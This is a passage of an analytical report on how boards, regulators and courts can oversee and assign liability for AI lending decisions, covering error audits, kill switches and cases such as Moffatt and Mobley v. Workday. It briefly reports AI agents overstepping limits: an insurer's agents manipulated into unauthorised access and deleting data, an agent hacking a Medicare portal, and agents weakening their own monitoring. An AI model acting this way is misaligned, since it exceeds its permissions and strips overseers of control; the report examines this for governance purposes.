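The board would need these arrangements less if reviewers reliably caught wrong refusals, but the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect that, and some financial regulators have doubts too. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a human in the loop. *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank in February that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. Firms that pay for reviewers have an interest in that conclusion,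 but the regulators do not.

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, warns that as the use of AI agents grows, people cannot practicably monitor the agents' decisions in real time. Freshfields' *AI in financial services* (2026) lists six forms of human oversight in the report. They range from approval of every decision to high-level command, and include "kill switches" and ways to contest an output. The final version, published on 15 October, sets out 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

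The IIF, a trade body for financial firms, asked the FSB to rename its practice on "human oversight" as "human accountability and effective oversight". The new name would do no harm if firms had to show that their oversight was effective. Otherwise a lender could dismiss its reviewers, put a director's name on an organisation chart and claim to have kept humans accountable, even though this would not correct any of the 1,500 wrong refusals.

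If regulators rely less on people who check individual decisions, they must rely more on how the company supervises the system as a whole. For the lender, this supervision has seven steps, and each can fail even when the records suggest it succeeded.

### Listing the critical decisions

A board cannot supervise a system it does not know about. The FSB describes large banks that keep a central inventory of their AI uses, recording the purpose, risk rating, dependencies, approvals and responsible staff for each. Banks that use agents have added to the inventory the tools each agent can access. Other banks, which use less AI, keep spreadsheets, which would probably be enough for the lender.

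The inventory should start from decisions. If the lender lists only the products it has bought, it will record one lending system. If it follows an application from start to finish, it may also find a fraud filter, a tool that reads payslips and a chatbot that tells people whether to apply. The last two could cause many wrong refusals or keep people from applying at all.

An inventory of AI tools goes out of date when staff use unapproved tools or a supplier adds AI to software the company already has. The FSB reports that some banks check suppliers' release notes for such additions. The lender's internal auditors could also pick 20 refused applications, trace all the software that handled them, and check that it is listed in the inventory the board reads.

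### Setting limits on the system

The FSB suggests that the board and senior management set boundaries for AI when they decide how much risk to accept. They could, for example, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. The lender's board might decide that no refusal goes out until a person has read the file, that no agent may promise a loan, and that management must pause the system if its error rate rises too far.

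A limit such as "the system must treat applicants fairly" will never stop anything, because nobody can tell when the system has crossed it. Directors can test a limit by asking for last month's figure and the name of the person who would act on a breach. They should also look at what happened after earlier breaches. If management asked for a higher limit each time, the limit is being changed to fit the system's behaviour and does not restrain it.

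Limits also fail when they exist only in a policy document. DIGIT describes an FSB case study in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB recommends giving each agent only the access it needs for its task. If an agent has no technical means of sending letters, it cannot send a refusal by mistake, whatever the applicant writes on the form.

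### Getting information from the developer

The lender can test its system's outputs, but only the developer knows what data it trained the model on, which faults other customers have reported and when the next update is due. The FSB calls this an "information gap". It also describes an "accountability gap", in which a bank remains accountable for the outcomes of a system that someone else built.

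Financial firms often use AI that they only partly understand or that an outside supplier provides. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI and that about a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, and that the suppliers' share had risen from 17% two years earlier. The survey covered 118 firms and predates most use of agents. It did not measure how well boards oversee AI, but directors are unlikely to understand a system better than the staff who report to them.

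The lender should close these gaps before it signs the contract. The FSB recommends terms on access, audit, information, data, business continuity and termination. The most useful term for the lender is probably advance notice of any change to the model. The lender should also ask for error rates by type of applicant, prompt notice of faults found elsewhere, and a log of which model version produced each output. Piernot notes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result.

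A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all this. It could join other customers in a pooled audit, which the FSB mentions as an option. If ten lenders use the same system, they can share the cost of one thorough inspection, and the developer has to host only one team.

Developers also offer "model cards", documents that describe a model's data, uses and limitations. The FSB says the cards are generally not tailored to finance and may not explain how to integrate a model safely. A card could accurately state that a model performs less well on irregular incomes without mentioning that it misreads payslips from nursing agencies.

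Contractual audit rights can be useless in practice. The lender can test its own by asking the developer to reconstruct one refusal from six months ago. If the developer cannot identify the model version, or takes three months to reply, the right will not help when a regulator asks the same question.

If a supplier will not provide enough information, the FSB recommends compensating controls, such as extra testing before use, restriction to low-risk tasks and closer human oversight. It calls these controls "sub-optimal" and says that a firm may decide not to use the system if they do not reduce the risk enough. Lending decisions are critical, so restricting the system to low-risk tasks would rule out using it to refuse loans. The lender would have to rely on testing or find another supplier.

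### Testing the outcomes

Testing can answer questions about a model that directors could not answer by studying it. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) summarises the case of a large bank that built a machine-learning model for trading. The bank expected it to outperform the existing non-AI model, but in tests it did not do so consistently. Its training data also differed from live data, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Another bank used generative AI to draft credit proposals, cutting the time for a first draft from over a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with only about 80% accuracy, and a board can weigh that figure without knowing why the tool makes mistakes.

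The lender can estimate its system's error rate by picking refusals at random and having experts decide each one again from the original documents. Suppose they check 300 refusals and find 15 wrong. The best estimate is 5%, but another 300 files would probably give a slightly different result. With 95% confidence, the true rate is between roughly 3% and 8%, or 900 to 2,400 wrong refusals a year.

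If the experts find no errors in 300 files, the system may still make some. When a share $p$ of all refusals is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit after a clean sample is

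$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the lender would need to review about 3,000 files and find no errors. The table assumes 20 minutes per file and 30,000 refusals a year.

| Refusals checked | Found wrong | Likely error rate | Wrong refusals a year | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 3% to 8% | 900 to 2,400 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 3.9% to 6.4% | 1,170 to 1,920 | 400 |
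| 300 | 0 | Below 1% | Fewer than 300 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% | Fewer than 30 | 1,000 |

Auditing four times as many files only halves the width of the range, so the board should set its limit as a number of errors in the sample. A rule that the error rate must stay below 6% is impossible to apply when the audit puts the rate between 3% and 8%. An easier rule to apply is that management must pause the system if an audit of 300 files finds more than 20 wrong refusals. If the true rate stayed at 5%, this rule would cause a needless pause after fewer than one audit in ten. If the rate doubled to 10%, it would trigger a pause more than nine times in ten.

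The experts also make mistakes. If they miss one wrong refusal in five and found 15, the sample probably contained about 19. False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Experts who wrongly object to one correct refusal in 200 would report about 15 errors in 3,000 files even if the system had made none. A second expert should check every reported error, which takes little time when there are few.

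### What a random sample misses

Suppose the system wrongly refuses 30 agency nurses a year because it misreads their payslips. They make up 0.1% of all refusals, so a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of including none of them. If the sample does include one, the auditors see a single mistake and may not recognise a pattern. The lender would do better to draw some files from groups it has reason to worry about. If the lender refuses 600 agency workers a year, including these 30 nurses, a random sample of 60 from that group has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the nurses.

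Sampling is even less use against disasters that have not happened yet. If a corrupted data feed will one day cause the system to refuse every applicant, last year's files will not show it. A sample of refusals also excludes wrong approvals, leaked personal data and applicants who gave up before receiving a decision. To guard against these problems, the lender has to test the system with deliberately bad inputs, set automatic alarms and think through what could go wrong. It can never be sure it has thought of everything, which is one reason to keep a way to stop the system.

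An audit also describes the system as it was when it made the sampled decisions. If the developer releases an update the day after an annual audit and the error rate doubles, the lender could go almost a year without finding out. Spreading the 300 files over the year would not help much. In a monthly batch of 25, auditors would find on average 1.25 wrong refusals at the old rate and 2.5 at the new one, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

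A better check is to keep 1,000 old applications that experts have already decided and run them through every new version before it goes live. Staff then need to review only the cases where the old and new versions give different results. The lender should withhold the correct answers from the developer, which might tune the model to pass. This check depends on the developer announcing its updates. If the test results change in a month with no announced update, the lender knows that something has changed.

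### Who does the measuring

The choice of auditor can matter as much as the size of the sample. The Kakabadses point out that vendors test systems to reduce their own liability, not to satisfy a customer's board. The lender's credit department chose the system and may not want to find faults in it. The FSB says that auditors and testers should remain separate from the development team and have enough skill and authority to challenge it.

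Certificates provide less assurance than directors may think. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, requires an outside audit. But the standard concerns how a company manages AI, so a well-organised lender could be certified while its system wrongly refuses 1,500 people a year.

Some AI developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in 2026 several companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. With inside access, they can learn things that no customer could, such as how a developer responds when its own staff report a fault. That could help a lender decide whether to trust a supplier, but it would not show whether the lender's system misreads agency payslips, because an evaluator of a general-purpose model has no reason to look at the lender's files.

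The lender needs its own auditor, internal or external, who personally selects the sample and reports to a board committee. The audit is not independent if the credit department chooses the files or edits the findings before the committee sees them. Directors should become suspicious if several years of audits produce no unwelcome findings.

### Deciding what reaches the board

Directors see only what someone sends them, as *ASIC v Bekier* showed. Bouzoukas proposes a regular dashboard showing how many AI systems the company uses and at what level of risk, how far it has adopted recognised standards, and how many significant incidents it has had. He also wants management to define which incidents must go to a board committee. A law firm's article on Mondaq similarly recommends periodic reports that classify AI uses by risk, impact and importance to decisions.

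Such a dashboard would show the lender's directors one high-risk system, a certificate and no incidents. All of that could be true while the system wrongly refuses six people a day, because nobody has classified a wrong refusal as an incident. The directors also need figures on results: the latest audited error rate with its range, the rate for the worst-affected group, how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and any change to the model since the last audit.

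Some problems need to reach the committee before its next quarterly meeting. The lender could require management to tell the committee's chair within two days if an audit finds a breach of the limit, the developer reports a serious fault, or several reviewers find the same mistake. Reviewers and auditors also need a way to contact the committee without going through the head of credit.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in 2026 illustrates how delays add up. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of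 past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

Staff at the agency first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response.

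The email arrived 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Better detection would have shortened the first delay, and a deadline for telling those affected would have shortened the second. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and then took a week to reach the top of the government. Services Australia was the agent's target, whereas the lender deploys its own system, but a warning from the lender's developer would pass through the same stages. If an update doubled the error rate to 10% and the news took 83 days to arrive, the system would wrongly refuse about 340 more people in the meantime.

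The lender can put a notification deadline in the contract and make a named person responsible for the inbox that receives the warnings. It can then ask the developer to send a mock warning, without telling the staff, and time how long it takes to reach the committee's chair. If the warning never arrives, an incident report that lists no problems is little evidence that there were none.

The lender should also protect its records from the system. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. The lender should store its logs where the agent has no permission to change them, and have someone check that logging has not stopped and no entries are missing.

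### Stopping the system

A board that meets a few times a year cannot stop the system in an emergency, so it has to give that authority to someone else, preferably a person whose bonus does not depend on the number of loans, such as the chief risk officer. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays. The board could let either of them stop the system without permission but require its own approval before anyone restarts it. Otherwise the credit department may switch the system back on as soon as the queue of applications grows.

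Stopping the system would leave most applicants waiting. The lender receives 400 applications a day, and assessing each by hand takes 20 minutes, so it would need about 17 people working eight-hour days. Its six reviewers can assess only 144. After five days without the system, 1,280 applications would be waiting. A chief risk officer who expects that backlog will hesitate to stop the system on suspicion alone, even with full authority.

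The FSB recommends exit plans that include another supplier or the ability to continue by hand. It also mentions version control, which would let the lender return to an earlier configuration. That is probably the quickest remedy for a bad update, though it won't help with a fault that was always there. A second supplier helps only if its system does not run on the same underlying model. The lender could also keep a simple scorecard, a fixed table of points for income, debts and repayment history. If staff can score an application in five minutes, 400 applications take about 33 hours of staff time. The scorecard might make more mistakes than the AI system normally does, but it only needs to make fewer than the system makes when it is faulty.

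Agents are harder to stop cleanly. In a response to the FSB's consultation, an individual named Stephen T quotes the consultation report's statement that overriding an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible", and asks for a tested way to deactivate agents. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that in July the Bank was considering similar switches for AI trading. A switch does not undo commitments an agent has already made, so the lender also needs a list of what the agent has left unfinished.

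A fallback weakens over time because staff who knew how to assess applications leave, and their replacements have only ever checked the system's work. The FSB's final report lists this loss of skill among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT. The surest sign that a fallback has weakened is that nobody can say when the company last used it. To test its fallback, the lender could run without the system for one ordinary day each quarter and count how many applications its staff decide, and how many of those decisions an auditor agrees with.

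### Recording the reasons for relying on it

The directors still have to decide whether to use the system, and they should record their reasons. Devin, another respondent to the FSB's consultation, wants firms to be able to show why relying on an AI output was justified at the time. The Kakabadses similarly distinguish a board that is accountable, because its approval is on record, from one that is "answerable", because a director can explain in plain language why the decision was reasonable even if it later turns out badly.

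A useful record for the lender might fit on two pages. It would give the system's error rate and its range, name the person who measured it, and compare it with that of the lender's staff or another system. It would explain how the directors weighed a wrong refusal against a wrong approval, which groups the system serves badly, and what the lender does for them. It would also state which results would make the board stop using the system. Naming the people who checked the evidence also matters legally, because the statutory protection for directors probably covers reliance on people but not on an AI output.

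The FSB adds that boards should revisit decisions not to use AI. If the lender rejected a system in 2024 because it made too many errors, a better one may now wrongly refuse fewer people than the lender's staff do.

A record fails when someone writes it to justify a decision the board has already made. Such a record may be dated after the vote, or repeat last year's wording although the error rate has changed. It may also contain no evidence against the system, though any system that decides 100,000 applications has probably produced some. The bank that postponed its trading model had a test the model could fail. The lender's directors should likewise be able to name a result that would have changed their vote.

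Directors who keep candid records take a risk. A record that the system wrongly refuses between 900 and 2,400 people a year shows that the board looked for the truth, but a lawyer for those applicants could also use it to show that the board knew about the errors and carried on. Company lawyers may therefore advise directors to record less. Directors who follow that advice will find it harder to show later that they had good reasons for their decisions, and the next board will have to work out for itself why the lender trusted the system.

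## Making responsibility enforceable

A board that skips the audits, gives nobody the power to stop the system and keeps no record of its reasons will face consequences only if someone can impose them. Directors owe their existing duties to the company, so a refused applicant can rarely enforce them. Lawmakers who want stronger enforcement can name the board in a statute, make one manager answerable, require a signature, fine the company, or hold it liable without proof that any individual was at fault. They have tried each of these in finance, accounting or cybersecurity, which gives some idea of how each would work for the lender.

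### Naming the board

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed the computer systems of banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives a firm's management body "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. The directors must approve the firm's resilience strategy, budget for it, review the use of outside suppliers and keep their own knowledge up to date. Article 20 of NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health, similarly requires boards to approve and oversee security measures and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold board members liable if their organisations break the directive's rules on those measures.

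A statute like DORA settles in advance whether a subject needs the board's own attention. For AI, Bell could say only that the need is arguable. Directors covered by DORA cannot defend themselves to a regulator by saying they left technology to the IT department. A similar law for critical AI decisions could require the lender's board to set the limit on errors and read the audit.

A duty shared by ten directors is hard to enforce against any one of them. Germany's law implementing NIS2 makes managers liable to their own company under ordinary company law, which adds little to what they already owed. Neither NIS2 nor DORA has much of a track record yet. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission was still pressing 19 of the 27 member states to finish putting NIS2 into national law. DORA also mainly covers outages and cyberattacks, so a lending system that never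 went down but misread every agency nurse's payslips might attract little attention under it.

### Naming one manager

The United Kingdom's senior managers regime, which started with banks in 2016, requires a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first passed a law requiring managers to prove they had taken such steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof back on the regulator.

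The case most like the lender's is that of TSB, a British bank. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by another company in its group, and many customers lost access. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The regulator looked at what he had done to check the supplier's claims and did not need to show that he understood every part of the platform. It could judge a manager who accepted an AI developer's error rates in the same way.

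Such cases are rare. In the regime's first five years, regulators fined only one senior manager, Jes Staley of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. The regime may still have changed behaviour. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved, though firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The low number of fines could mean that managers are careful or that cases are too hard to prove.

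Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Regulators can disqualify an executive who fails to take reasonable steps. Companies must hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for four years, and reduce it if the executive breaches their duties. Parliament decided against fining executives for such breaches. Cutting a bonus is much quicker than winning a court case, but it relies on the company to punish its own executives.

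The chief risk officer is the obvious person for the lender to name as responsible, provided she can stop the system and pay for the audits. If the head of credit controls the system and the audit budget instead, naming the chief risk officer only gives the regulator someone convenient to blame.

### Requiring a signature

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed American company to certify its financial reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false statements, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certification faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the offence is wilful.

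The first chief executive to stand trial under these provisions was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five of its former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors have seldom used the provisions since. If an offence requires knowledge, executives have an incentive to avoid learning about wrongdoing.

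A signature can still change what people do before they sign. Many chief executives now ask the managers below them to certify their own figures first, which makes more people check the accounts but also spreads the blame to those managers. The number of corrections American companies made to their published accounts peaked in 2006 and then fell for years. But the Act had also created a new regulator for auditors and tightened the rules on internal controls, so nobody can credit the signatures alone for the fall.

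A certificate about AI is much easier to check if it states specific findings. If the lender's chief executive certifies that "human oversight is effective", a prosecutor will struggle to prove her wrong. But anyone with the audit file can check her statement that an independent auditor chose 300 refusals at random and found 15 errors.

### Fining the company

A company has more money than its managers, sets the reviewers' budget and is still there if managers resign before an investigation ends. A regulator can usually fine it by proving only that it broke the rule. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a developer or deployer that breaches them will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

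Shareholders ultimately pay such a fine, and the manager who saved money on reviewers may have left with a bonus. TSB paid almost 600 times as much as Abarca did. A fine also deters a company only if the company expects someone to notice the breach.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools shows how easily regulators can miss violations. Employers must publish an independent bias audit of their tools, and *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a penalty of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one that did not comply. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Anyone could check these duties on a website, but a sham review would be harder to detect because the evidence is in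 the company's own logs.

### What 300 sham reviews could cost

Suppose 1,200 of the lender's refused applicants ask for the human review that Colorado's law offers. The lender reviews 900 files properly and gives the other 300 to someone who confirms each refusal after a minute. Proper reviews of those 300 would have taken 100 hours and cost $4,500. The sham reviews cost $225, so the lender saves $4,275.

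Violations of the Act carry penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state's consumer protection statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-112*, counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction. The maximum for 300 sham reviews is therefore

$$300 \times \$20{,}000 = \$6{,}000{,}000$$

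The total could be higher, because the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act* summary gives a maximum penalty of $50,000 for a violation against an elderly person. If 30 of the 300 applicants were elderly, the total would rise to $6.9 million.

No lender would expect to pay that much. The expected penalty is the maximum multiplied by the chance that the attorney general discovers the reviews, the chance that the lender cannot escape the penalty by curing the violation first, and the share of the maximum that the court imposes, which may be small. The figures below are illustrative, but the 6% chance of detection is close to New York City's record, where officials found one violation and auditors found 17.

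| Chance of detection | Chance that a cure is unavailable | Share of the maximum imposed | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | $6,000,000 |
| 6% | 100% | 10% | $36,000 |
| 6% | 50% | 10% | $18,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | $3,000 |
| 6% | 0% | 10% | $0 |

Cheating usually costs the lender more than it saves at a 6% chance of detection, but less than it saves at 1% if the other assumptions stay the same. To deter cheating, the three discounts together must leave at least $4,275 of the $6 million maximum, or about 0.07%. That threshold is low, but the amount left might still fall below it if the attorney general's office never examined review times.

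The right to cure has the largest effect. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation if a cure is possible. If the lender can cure the violation by properly carrying out the 300 reviews, it only spends the $4,500 later than it should have, so a lender that cared only about cost would wait for the notice.

ArentFox Schiff notes that companies get no chance to cure knowing or repeated violations. Three hundred one-minute reviews look like repeated violations, and a manager who set a target of one minute per file would find it hard to deny knowing about them. But a lender that never timed its reviewers could claim it did not know, which is a strong reason for the law to require records of how long each review took.

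Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the court order in xAI's lawsuit temporarily prevents even that. More people would look for violations if applicants could sue, but an applicant cannot see how long her review lasted, and her losses may be too small to cover a lawyer's fees. Businesses also fear lawsuits over the wording of a notice. A legislature could address that concern by letting people sue over a missing or sham review while leaving disputes about notices to the state.

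Companies can also set penalties by contract. For example, an outside firm hired to review the lender's refusals could promise to pay if it fails to keep competent reviewers available. Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) formally models how large a penalty courts would enforce. If the lender can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be twice its loss to compensate it fully. In the model, low expectations of enforcement can be self-fulfilling. If courts enforce only ordinary compensation, a firm with real reviewers cannot make a convincing promise, so clients do not pay extra for it, and courts see no special interest to protect. Bauer assumed the model's main values instead of estimating them from cases, and he has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs a compliance consultancy.

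### How courts treat outsiders' claims

People harmed by an AI system can sometimes sue under laws that don't mention AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount after travelling, although another page on the airline's website said they could not. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took it to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

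Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt did not have to identify an employee who had made a mistake. The decision does not bind other courts, but Petrin finds the same approach elsewhere. Courts ask what the organisation did, including how it designed and controlled the system, rather than whether the AI itself did wrong.

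An AI-assisted decision is harder for an outsider to challenge when a human had the final say. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose developer kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores if the scores did not determine the sentence, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. Loomis lost his challenge; the trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

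Nobody can check a statement like that, and the lender's reviewers could make it about every refusal. The case shows how easily a human decision-maker can protect the use of an AI system from challenge. A court might treat a refused borrower differently, because Loomis was challenging a sentence rather than claiming compensation. Colorado's presumption of influence puts applicants in a better position, because the company has to produce evidence that its reviewer decided independently.

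### Mobley v. Workday

The most important pending case concerns whether the developer can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for race, age and disability discrimination.

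Workday argued that it only supplied software and that American discrimination law covers employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' *agent*, because they had allegedly delegated candidate screening to it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the decision partly to a concern about loopholes. If only employers could be liable, a company could hand its screening to a developer that the law did not reach.

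In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss most of the claims added later, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. One surviving claim is that the software can infer disability from gaps in employment history. The judge also held that California law can cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

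By November, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which it said could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

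Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit, and that employers' own recruiters decided whom to reject. It adds that the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it seems because most job applications fail anyway, so a tool could considerably lower someone's chances and still produce a similar list of rejections. A proper test would compare success rates for similar applicants with and without the tool.

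The argument about recruiters matters beyond this case. If a human decision always relieved the developer of liability, developers would have a strong reason to insist on a human reviewer, even one who did very little. The lender's developer could then try to avoid liability by saying that six reviewers had made all 30,000 refusals.

Workday also objects to the age claim on legal grounds. HR Dive reports its argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over *disparate impact*, which means a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a group. Two federal appeals courts have agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* adds that the federal employment agency had supported Mobley earlier in the case, but that President Trump ordered it in April 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still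 use the theory where a statute allows it.

Petrin warns that the agency ruling rests on discrimination statutes and may not extend further. An unfair or careless refusal is not necessarily discriminatory, so if the lender refused an agency nurse because its system misread her payslips, she would need to show that the error fell more heavily on a protected group or that the lender had broken another law.

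States are closing some of the gaps. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Colorado's Act sets out how courts divide liability under existing discrimination law. Developers and deployers each pay only for their own share of the fault (Holland & Knight, 2026). If a court found the lender 70% at fault and an insolvent developer 30%, an applicant owed $10,000 would collect only $7,000. A company also cannot use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discrimination.

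### Product liability and the gap in Europe

EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products sold from then on. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, without proof of fault, and expressly covers software, including AI. Bauer notes that it also gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

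These rules could help a patient injured by a faulty AI dosing system. The developer would owe her full compensation even if her doctor had carelessly approved the dose. But the directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, not purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan could not claim under it.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to the applicant. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. She would still have had to show the fault. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer sees no successor. Unless the refusal of her application breached the GDPR, which gives people a right to compensation, she must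 rely on ordinary national rules of evidence and fault.

### When the reviewer is at fault

The more the law relies on proving individual fault, the more tempting it is to look for it in the person who clicked "confirm". Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how blame then stops at the reviewer. In the Uber case, prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The lender could produce the same result by carefully recording each reviewer's decisions but not the targets managers had set.

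Legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta has proposed a test for when an operator, such as a reviewer, really had control. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) lists four conditions: the operator must have access to the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real possibility of contradicting it and have effective power to intervene. To be at fault, the operator must also have failed to use that control.

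A reviewer at the lender would meet the conditions if she had the payslips, knew that the system misread agency income, could disagree without losing her bonus and could reverse the refusal. If she had 20 minutes but confirmed the refusal after 40 seconds without opening the payslips, it would be fair to call her careless. If her manager allowed only one minute per file, she would have no real chance to contradict the system, and the fault would lie with whoever set that limit.

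Silva Urdaneta would still require proof that the poor review caused the harm. Nobody can be sure that a proper review would have caught a particular error, so courts may treat the loss as a lost chance. If a wrong refusal cost an applicant $5,000 and careful reviewers catch 40% of such errors, a court might award her 40% of her loss, or $2,000. The percentage would come from the lender's tests with planted errors, which gives applicants another reason to ask for them.

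When the reviewer lacked control, a court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, such as the staffing, the screen design or an unannounced change to the model, because liability does not pass automatically to the lender or the developer. Silva Urdaneta studied the rules on employee liability in France and Spain. In France, an employee who stays within her assigned role is usually not personally liable to outsiders, so the applicant sues the employer. In Spain, the applicant can sue the employee too, and an employer that pays can try to recover the money from the employee. The French rule better protects reviewers from being held liable for failures they could not control.

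### Company liability without an individual at fault

Sometimes no individual has done enough wrong for the law to act. Suppose the lender's head of credit knows reviews take one minute, the personnel department knows bonuses depend on speed, and the IT manager knows the developer has changed the model. None of them knows that the system now wrongly refuses twice as many people. Petrin explains that in Canada and the United Kingdom, a company is traditionally liable outside contract only if the law can attribute a particular person's wrong to it. Some American courts have instead combined what several employees did or knew and treated the result as the company's own conduct or knowledge.

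Petrin would go further and ask whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. The applicant would then need to show that the lender's system of supervision was inadequate, without having to identify who was at fault. British criminal law has had a similar rule for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty of an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Such a rule for AI would make the lender liable for sham reviews unless it could show, for example, that it had tested its reviewers and given them enough time.

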